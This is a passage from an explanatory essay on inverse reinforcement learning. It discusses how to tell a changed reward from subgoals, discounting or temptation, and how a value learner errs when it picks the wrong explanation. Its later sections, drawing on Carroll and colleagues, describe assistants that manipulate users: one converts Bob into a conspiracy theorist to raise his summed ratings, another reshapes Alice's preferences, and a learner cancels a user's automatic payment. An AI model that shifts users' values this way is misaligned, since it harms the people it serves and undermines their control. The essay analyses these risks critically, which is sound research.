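The superscripts distinguish the two experts, and $v$ is the value of each state. A grid of 100 squares with four actions gives 400 equations in 200 unknown values. The experts' behaviour identifies the reward, up to a constant, exactly when the equations determine everything except one overall shift in the values, which here means that the coefficient matrix has rank 199.

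Rolland and colleagues confirmed that a small difference between environments can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant. In one grid, the agent moved to a random neighbouring square instead of the intended one 20% of the time, and in the other, 40% of the time. The condition held, and their method recovered the reward up to a constant. The method also worked when the environment stayed the same but the experts had two known discount factors.

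They suggest that one expert could take the place of several if her environment varied over time, she adapted to it, and her reward stayed fixed. For a segmented demonstration, we want to find out whether the reward did stay fixed. There are about twice as many equations as unknowns, so we can also use them to test this assumption. If an observer combines the expert's early behaviour in one environment with her later behaviour in another, and her reward changed in between, the equations will usually have no solution.

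As with the earlier comparison of discount factors, a failure could also mean that the state or the model of her planning is wrong. Repeating the comparison within the early segment would help detect this, because if no single reward fits her early behaviour in two environments, the model was already inadequate before the supposed change.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can fully identify the reward if the state includes a variable that evolves on its own, unaffected by the agent or the rest of the state. A clock is such a variable, and so is a mode that follows its own Markov chain. For example, adding 5 to every reward on Tuesdays won't change what anyone does, because no action affects what day it is.

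Similarly, an observer can add the same amount to every reward in the woman's café mode without changing her behaviour, so her choices can't show whether she is better off in café mode or home mode. This ambiguity doesn't hide a change in ranking, however, because the amount is added to every alternative in that mode.

The observer may also be able to predict behaviour without fully identifying the reward. In a simulation where a changing wind pushed the agent around a grid, data from four experts in different wind conditions were enough to find a policy that was optimal under new conditions. Adding more experts gave no further information about the reward.

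### Preparing for a change or preventing it

If the woman knows she will want to go home after the café, she might buy a cheaper ticket in advance. Like the choice of letterbox, this would show that she plans ahead but not whether her reward is fixed.

We can learn more by offering her a way to prevent the switch. If she opposes her future wish to leave the café, she might pay to make leaving difficult, just as the law student might sign a contract to stay in law. But declining the offer proves little, because she may not foresee the change or may not mind it.

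Preparation can also take less obvious forms. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) studies an agent who decides what to learn before making a choice, knowing that her preferences may change in between. Here $p$ is the probability of a change and $c$ measures its size, with $c = 1$ meaning no change. An agent who foresees the change will avoid learning about one attribute of the options entirely if

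$$\sqrt{p}\,(c-1) \ge 1$$

For $c = 3$, the agent avoids free information when the chance that her preferences will change is at least 25%. An agent who wrongly expects her preferences to stay the same learns as if they could not change. Avoiding free information could therefore be a sign that someone expects her preferences to change, although she might also avoid it because she finds it unpleasant.

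The most important confound is that an agent may resist its future choices even though its tastes won't change.

### Reversals without a change of taste

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day arrives, she takes the $100.

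Hyperbolic discounting can explain this. In one simple version, the value of a reward $d$ days away is its amount multiplied by $1/(1+d)$. The 110 dollars in 31 days are worth 3.44 to her today, and the 100 dollars in 30 days are worth 3.23. Thirty days later, the values are 55 and 100. With a constant discount factor of 0.9 per day, the 100 dollars would be worth slightly more on both occasions, so she would never reverse her choice.

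She ranks the same two payments differently on the two dates only because the delays have changed. This looks like a reward change, though her valuation of money and her discounting rule have stayed the same. To test for a change of taste, the experimenter has to repeat the original delays as well as the payments, for example by asking her on day 30 to choose between 100 dollars in another 30 days and 110 in another 31. If her discounting rule is stable, she will again prefer the 110.

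The same thing can happen on a walk. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 to a woman and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 20. The doughnut shop is three steps away, and the café is five steps away by a direct route that passes the shop's door. Under the same discounting rule, with delay counted in steps, the doughnut is worth 2.5 at the start and the meal 3.33, so she sets out for the café. At the shop's door, the doughnut is worth 10 and the meal only 6.67, so she goes in.

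Evans and colleagues call an agent naive if it doesn't foresee such reversals. A sophisticated agent predicts its own choices correctly and may avoid the temptation. If a longer route to the café takes six steps and misses the shop, the meal is worth 2.86 by that route, more than the 2.5 for a doughnut, so a sophisticated agent takes it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) also considers resolute agents, which in this example would keep to their original plan and walk past the shop. So one set of tastes and one discounting rule can produce three different routes.

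An observer who assumed a constant discount factor could easily misread both the naive and the sophisticated agent. The naive agent seems to change its mind at the shop door, and the sophisticated agent seems to have a subgoal somewhere along its detour. The sophisticated agent would also pay to have the shop closed, just as someone resisting a reward change might. Moving both options further away helps to tell whether nearness or a change in reward caused a reversal. If nearness caused it, the agent should go back to preferring the café, but it should not if it has lost interest in the café for good.

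Evans and colleagues built a model that infers an agent's preferences, beliefs and discounting together. They gave it data from three trips, in which the agent chose a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as noise.

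In an experiment with 50 people, 54% also thought the agent preferred the café. This only weakly supports the model, because 54% is too close to an even split to show what most people would think. But it suggests that people don't simply count how often an agent chooses each option.

In another experiment, background knowledge affected how people explained an agent's actions. People who had already seen the agent go to the vegetarian café twice gave their highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Other participants, who lacked this information and wrote their own explanations, more often cited ordinary preferences or false beliefs. For instance, the agent might not have known that a nearer doughnut shop was open. To distinguish temptation from a reward change, an observer therefore needs to know the demonstrator's earlier choices and beliefs.

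### Asking the demonstrator

The simplest approach with people is to ask them. An interviewer could ask the woman at the start and again at the letterbox, "If you still had the letter, would you rather post it or go straight home?" If her objective is fixed, she should give the same answer both times. If she says at the letterbox that she no longer cares about posting the letter, her reward may have changed.

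Her answer can also reveal desires that her actions don't. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model might predict the smoking accurately and still fail to identify what this person values.

But people may misunderstand a question or invent a reason after they have acted. The wording can also influence the answer, as it may have when Baker and colleagues asked what goal an alien had "in mind" at an earlier moment. "Did you change your mind?" is an especially poor question, because someone who only changed plans after finding the café closed could truthfully answer yes. It's better to ask about specific alternatives, both before and after the apparent switch. Comparing these people with a separate group who do the task without questions would show whether the interview changes what people do.

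### What a study should report

These confounds call for more than a good fit with several reward functions. A study that claims a reward change should report the following:

| Choice or data to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The variables in the state, and how the researchers measured them independently of the behaviour to be explained | A missing letter, need or belief can make one reward look like two |
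| The fit of a single-reward model with the same memory and information as the switching model | Otherwise, the advantage may come from memory instead of a second reward |
| Results for demonstrators who foresee later rewards and for those who don't | A wrong assumption about planning can move the switch or distort the rewards |
| The discounting rule, and results under plausible alternatives | Hyperbolic discounting or greater patience can reverse choices without a change of taste |
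| The rule for choosing the number of modes, and whether predictions use the action they are meant to predict | Extra modes can improve the score without representing extra objectives |
| Repeated choices from the same state, with equal delays, before and after the switch | These test directly whether the ranking of futures changed |
| When the switch happens if the researchers move a goal, supply a subgoal or change a deadline | A switch that follows the task's requirements suggests a step in a plan |
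| Evidence that each demonstrator noticed and understood the intervention, and the amount of earlier practice | Ignorance, a failed devaluation or a habit can look like a separate desire |
| The environments used, and whether they identify a shared reward within each segment | Without this, two different fitted rewards may describe the same preferences |
| Any statements by the demonstrator, with the exact questions and their timing | Answers can separate new information from new desires, but depend on the wording |

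## What does a value learner get wrong if it picks the wrong explanation?

Telling a subgoal from a changed reward can take controlled experiments, repeated choices and careful interviews. Whether that effort is worthwhile depends on what someone will do with the answer. A value learner is a system that infers what a person wants to act for her or advise her, and it can do some jobs well without knowing which explanation is right.

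### When copying is enough

A learner that just has to predict or copy behaviour in unchanged surroundings needs only the demonstrator's policy. If two reward functions both give the woman an 85% chance of stepping left from square 2, they lead to the same prediction, whether she has a letter to post or will lose interest in the café at its door.

But the learner needs the policy for every situation it will meet, and a few demonstrations rarely cover them all. In the simulated parking task from the second section, Krishnan and colleagues trained one learner to copy five demonstrations directly. It parked perfectly as long as the car responded exactly to the controls. Once they added a little random error, its success rate dropped, presumably because the car drifted into positions that no demonstration covered. It then needed 40 demonstrations to match a learner that inferred subgoals from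 the demonstrations and practised for 250 attempts.

Subgoals don't automatically help in unfamiliar positions. As Šošić and colleagues point out, Michini and How's model predicts which subgoal someone will pursue in a new state only from the number of recorded steps assigned to each. In the earlier example, two of the woman's six steps led to the left end of the street and four led home. If we ignore the chance of a new subgoal, the model gives her a one-third chance of heading for the left end and a two-thirds chance of heading home, wherever she is.

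Šošić and colleagues' extension tends to assign nearby states to the same subgoal. In the earlier comparison, it did well even when one fixed reward was spread over many states, while Michini and How's original did much worse on those problems. So a learner can describe one objective as a collection of subgoals and still act well, as long as actions keep leading to the same places.

### Pursuing a means that has lost its purpose

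The explanation starts to matter when the surroundings change. Suppose a woman walks to the bank every month to pay her rent. The walk has a reward of −1, and having the rent paid has a reward of 10. A learner that fits a separate reward to each segment can explain the walk only by giving the bank itself a reward $b$ greater than 1.

Then the bank offers to pay the rent automatically. This is worth 10 to her, while walking is worth 9. But a learner that adds up its segment rewards values the walk at $9 + b$, which is more than 10 for every $b$ that could have explained her behaviour. It will turn down the offer, and estimating $b$ more precisely from more recordings of her walks won't change that.

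An assistant with more power could do more harm. It might cancel an automatic payment she had set up herself, because the payment would end her visits. A bonus from a potential function, the kind Ng, Harada and Russell studied, would not have this effect. The learner would have to give the bonus back later, so it would gain nothing by preserving the visits.

Krishnan and colleagues tested whether rewards based on segments still work when the environment changes. They collected five parking demonstrations in one environment, then varied the car's starting position and the positions of the parked cars. The policies learned with subgoals worked very well from new starting positions and, to some extent, when the parked cars were moved. Policies that copied the demonstrations were less robust. Krishnan and colleagues explain that the right action in each position may change while the subgoals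 stay the same.

However, these changes left the subgoals useful, because the car still had to get into position before backing in. A harder test would widen the space until the car could drive straight in. Krishnan and colleagues varied the gap between the parked cars and found that the subgoals helped less as the gap grew, but they measured how often the car parked successfully, not whether it made unnecessary movements. The true reward they assume requires the car to reach every subgoal in order, so a car that drove straight into a wide space would have failed even though it was parked.

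Unnecessary subgoals can slow learning even in the original environment. In a maze with only one route to the exit, adding segments made learning 60% slower because ordinary IRL had already revealed the route.

### Inventing a plan the person never had

Now suppose the woman on the five-square street really did set out to spend an hour in the café, then lost interest at its door. A learner that assumes a single reward function can explain her walk by a reward of 10 for reaching the door and another 10 for then getting home. This fits her steps as well as the letter explanation does. But on her next free evening, a driverless car using this reward would take her to the café door and straight home again, because the reward gives no value to time inside.

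A learner whose state doesn't record time or progress makes a different mistake. It can give the café and home only one constant reward each, so it blends two wishes that she had at different times. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much harm such blending can do in a new environment.

Shehab and colleagues reused the open grid and the 50 steps from their test of switching rewards, but made one square the agent's home and put water in another. The agent's reward was a weighted sum of being at home and being at the water, and both weights drifted randomly from step to step. Each method had to recover a reward from behaviour on the open grid. The researchers then altered the grid by either adding walls or making some squares "sticky", so that any action taken there left the agent in place 80% of the time.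 For each recovered reward, they worked out the best policy on the altered grid and checked how well it predicted the behaviour of an agent with the true reward.

Their own method lets the reward change at every step but looks for as few underlying goals as possible. It arranges the rewards in a table with one column per step. If every column is a mixture of the same two goals, the table has a rank of at most 2, meaning two columns are enough to build all the others. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so the method minimises an easier substitute, the nuclear norm.

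For comparison, they used an IRL method that assumes a constant reward. They specified in advance that only home and water mattered, so the method only had to find the constant weights. They also tested dynamic IRL and a policy copied unchanged from the open grid. The table shows the log-likelihood of the true agent's behaviour under each policy (closer to zero is better).

| Policy | Grid with walls | Grid with sticky squares |
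|---|---|---|
| Planned with the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Planned with the reward from their method | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Copied from the open grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Planned with the constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Planned with dynamic IRL's reward | −1.355 | −1.278 |

If these are averages per action, the constant reward typically gave the agent's actions on the grid with walls a probability of 26.6%, and their method gave them 28.6%. Guessing among the five actions would give 20%, and the true reward gives only 28.7% because the agent's choices are noisy. Over 50 steps, this difference of 2 percentage points makes a typical recording about 37 times as probable under their method as under the constant reward.

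The copied policy ignores the walls, yet it beat the constant reward on both grids. So in this test, knowing what the agent wanted at each point in time helped more than being able to plan a new route. But allowing the reward to change isn't enough by itself, because dynamic IRL did worse than the constant reward on the grid with walls. Dynamic IRL may have been at a disadvantage, since Shehab and colleagues gave it far fewer demonstrations in their related experiment on recovering the goals.

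The test also favoured their method because the reward it recovers varies with time, and the true weights varied on the same schedule on every grid. Suppose instead that an agent heads home after it has drunk. If new walls make the route to the water longer, it will head home later, but an agent following the time-based reward would leave at the old time, possibly before it had drunk. The learner would have mistaken a step in a plan for a change of reward. The method's advantage in the table therefore depends on the true reward having changed independently of the task.

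### Whose ranking counts

When the learner correctly identifies a subgoal, it can help with that subgoal for as long as doing so serves the larger objective. If the demonstrator's reward has really changed, the old and new rewards rank the same futures differently, and the learner has to decide which reward to serve.

Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. If this is a temptation she foresaw, her considered preferences may not have changed, and refusing would serve them. If she has come to care less about her health, refusing would serve preferences she no longer holds.

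An assistant can also cause the change. Suppose its training rewards it for Alice's long-term satisfaction. It may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than continually encouraging her to eat well. She would end up truly satisfied with a diet she once asked it to prevent.

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, an assistant can show conspiracy theories to Bob. Bob rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later showing at 100. The running total is −100 after one showing, 0 after two and 100 after three. An assistant that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time work in much the same way.

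They compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts. Five of them show the main difficulties:

| Whose evaluation counts | What the assistant does if Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories | Weakness of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him | It rewards the assistant for making him easier to satisfy |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even if it plans only one step ahead | It ignores everything he wanted earlier |
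| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | It can entrench whatever he wanted at the start |
| Those he would have had without the assistant | Leaves him alone | It prevents the assistant from helping him to better values |
| Every one he could come to have | Leaves him alone | It may permit nothing except inaction |

Whether the third rule is safe depends on the starting point. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his reward, then under this rule the assistant should keep him one, and convert him back if he ever changes his mind. The rule also doesn't always preserve the values it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. Under the third rule, the assistant should motivate him to become a poet, and keep encouraging him even after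 he comes to dislike the life and gets a reward of −10 per step.

Limiting how far ahead the assistant plans removes its incentive to convert Bob under the first rule, but not its incentive to serve clickbait, which brings reward immediately and loses the user's trust later. An assistant that planned further ahead would take that loss into account.

If the learner treats every change as a step in one plan, it may not detect this kind of influence. It would explain Bob's early dislike of conspiracy theories and his later enthusiasm for them by a single objective that had always led to them, and so count his conversion as progress.

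One objection to Carroll and colleagues' analysis is that Bob's conversion may be a change of belief rather than reward. If he watches the videos because he now thinks they are true, his reward may be the same as before, and the assistant has misled him. It should then correct his beliefs, and there may be no conflict of values. Their definition of a cognitive state covers both kinds of change, which makes the problem look more uniform than it is. The problem remains in the poet's case, though, because the poet needn't have believed anything false.

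Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are simple. They also assume that the designer knows how a person's evaluations change and what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing. They argue that the first assumption strengthens their conclusion, since even full knowledge of these changes doesn't determine which evaluation should count. That seems right, but the second assumption is more troublesome because it is hard to say what someone who has used an assistant for years would have wanted without it.

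People face the same question when they make decisions that will change them. The *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* gives the example of a job with frequent travel, which someone might be delighted to get at 20 and strongly prefer to avoid at 40. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew asks whether such a person should decide by her current, past or future values, or by some combination. In a later essay, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he explains that he wrote the book after spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. He answers that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values that has to make one decision.

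A simple way to combine the selves is to take a weighted average of their ratings. Suppose the 20-year-old rates the travelling job at 10 and a desk job at 6, and her 40-year-old self would rate them at 2 and 7. With equal weights, the desk job averages 6.5 and the travelling job 6. If her present self gets 60% of the weight, the travelling job averages 6.8 and the desk job 6.4. Which job comes out ahead depends on the weights, so the choice of weights needs its own justification.

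It also assumes that the two selves' rewards are on the same scale, which a value learner can't establish from behaviour. As the first section explained, doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves a Boltzmann policy unchanged. Someone who chooses more consistently at 40 than at 20 may care more about the outcome or make fewer mistakes. The learner would have to assume one or the other before it could average the two rewards.

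Another objection applies if the collective includes only the selves that actually come to exist, because whoever controls which selves appear can then control the vote. An assistant could convert Bob early, so that the converted Bob's preferences over many days outweigh the earlier Bob's objection. Carroll and colleagues say that this possibility makes it harder to combine one person's preferences over time than to combine the preferences of different people. A person deciding whether to adopt a child has a milder version of the same problem, since the choice determines whether there will be a parent whose values need counting.

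### Stable values or dispositions that depend on context

Averaging the rankings of different selves assumes that each self has a ranking. One view, which underlies most IRL, is that stable values drive a person's behaviour, and that she acts differently in different places because her needs, information and opportunities differ. Stigler and Becker's proposal that economists treat tastes as constant is a strong version of this view.

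Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner put forward in 2022, describes values as dispositions that become active in particular contexts. When something rewarding happens, learning strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it. A child who enjoys juice learns to reach for it when she sees it, and later to plan ways to get it. Each disposition, or shard, affects her decisions mainly in contexts like those where she learned it. An adult has many shards, and several can influence one choice.

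If a person's values are stable, boundaries between segments should fall where she has completed a step, satisfied a need or learned something. Once the state includes these changes, a single reward should fit the demonstrations about as well as several. She should also trade one goal for another at the same rate in every segment, if her circumstances are the same.

If shard theory is right, segment boundaries should often follow cues, such as entering a kitchen or seeing a carton of juice. A person might give up ten minutes of play for juice when the carton is in view but not when it is in the fridge, even if she is equally thirsty both times and knows the juice is there. A learner that fits several rewards might then recover something close to her separate shards.

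Finding segments doesn't show whether a demonstrator has one fixed reward or several different ones, because either can explain them. A stable objective with several parts produces segments, as when a woman posts a letter and then goes home. Shards needn't produce any, because two that are active together may lead to a steady compromise at every step. In SWIRL's model of mice, the chance of switching to another reward depends on the mouse's location. We would expect this if places activate dispositions, but also if the mouse has one objective and its location is a clue to whether it has just drunk.

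Comparing trade-offs under different cues would give better evidence, but either side could explain away an unwelcome result. A defender of stable values can add the sight of the carton to the state, and a defender of shards can add another shard for each new context. Both views are testable only if their defenders say beforehand which cues or needs matter.

The dispute affects how far a learner should extrapolate. If values are stable, what the learner has learned in familiar situations should carry over to new ones, after allowing for the person's needs and beliefs. If values depend on context, the person may have no settled ranking of options unlike any she has met, and the learner would be supplying one for her. An assistant that chose which cues she saw could also alter her decisions without changing her lasting dispositions.

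### Acting while both explanations remain possible

A learner often has to act before it knows which explanation is right. It can keep both, give each a probability and compare what they recommend. In the bank example, suppose it is 80% confident that the woman visits the bank only to pay her rent. The alternative is that she enjoys talking to the cashier, which makes each visit worth an extra 4:

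| | She only wants the rent paid (80%) | She also enjoys the visit (20%) | Average loss from choosing this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic payment | 10 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Walking to the bank | 9 | 13 | 0.8 |

Without more information, the learner should choose automatic payment. This loses 3 if she enjoys the visit, so the average loss is 0.6. If a question would annoy her by less than that, the learner should ask. Once the learner is 95% confident that she doesn't enjoy the visit, the average loss falls to 0.15, and a question that annoys her by 0.5 is no longer worthwhile. If the learner is only deciding whether to remind her that the rent is due, it doesn't need to ask, because the right choice is the same under both explanations.

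To find where the explanations differ, the learner has to consider situations that haven't happened yet. Šošić and colleagues calculate how uncertain their model is about the demonstrator's action in each state. For a robot arm that moved round a loop of targets, the calculation showed uncertainty in the middle of the loop, where there were no demonstrations. A learner could ask for some there. But under both accounts of the woman's visits, she will walk to the bank next month, so this calculation would show no uncertainty about it. The accounts differ only in what she would do if the bank paid her rent automatically, so it would be useful to ask her whether she would still go in that case.

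How long her answer stays useful depends on whether her reward can change. If it is fixed, one honest answer may be enough. If her preference has a 5% chance of changing each month, the chance that it stays the same for a year is only 54%, so the learner should give old answers less weight and ask again before important decisions.

But asking again can't correct for the learner's own influence. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants more conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about retraining a system on a person's latest preferences, because the person may again endorse preferences that the system itself locked in. So the learner has to consider its influence before it acts.

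It should also prefer steps it can undo. It could set up automatic payment for one month and see whether the woman still goes to the bank. Closing her local account would save a small fee, but it might take away something she valued if the visits weren't only a means to an end.

Carroll and colleagues' most cautious rule, the last in the table of rules for Bob, allows a policy only if every evaluation the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it chooses one that no other can beat on some evaluations without doing worse on others. A learner could apply the same test to its competing explanations, but it might then hardly ever be able to act, and it can't always undo the effects of waiting. If the rent is due tonight and the woman isn't answering her phone, doing nothing would leave the rent unpaid, even though she wants it paid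 under both explanations.
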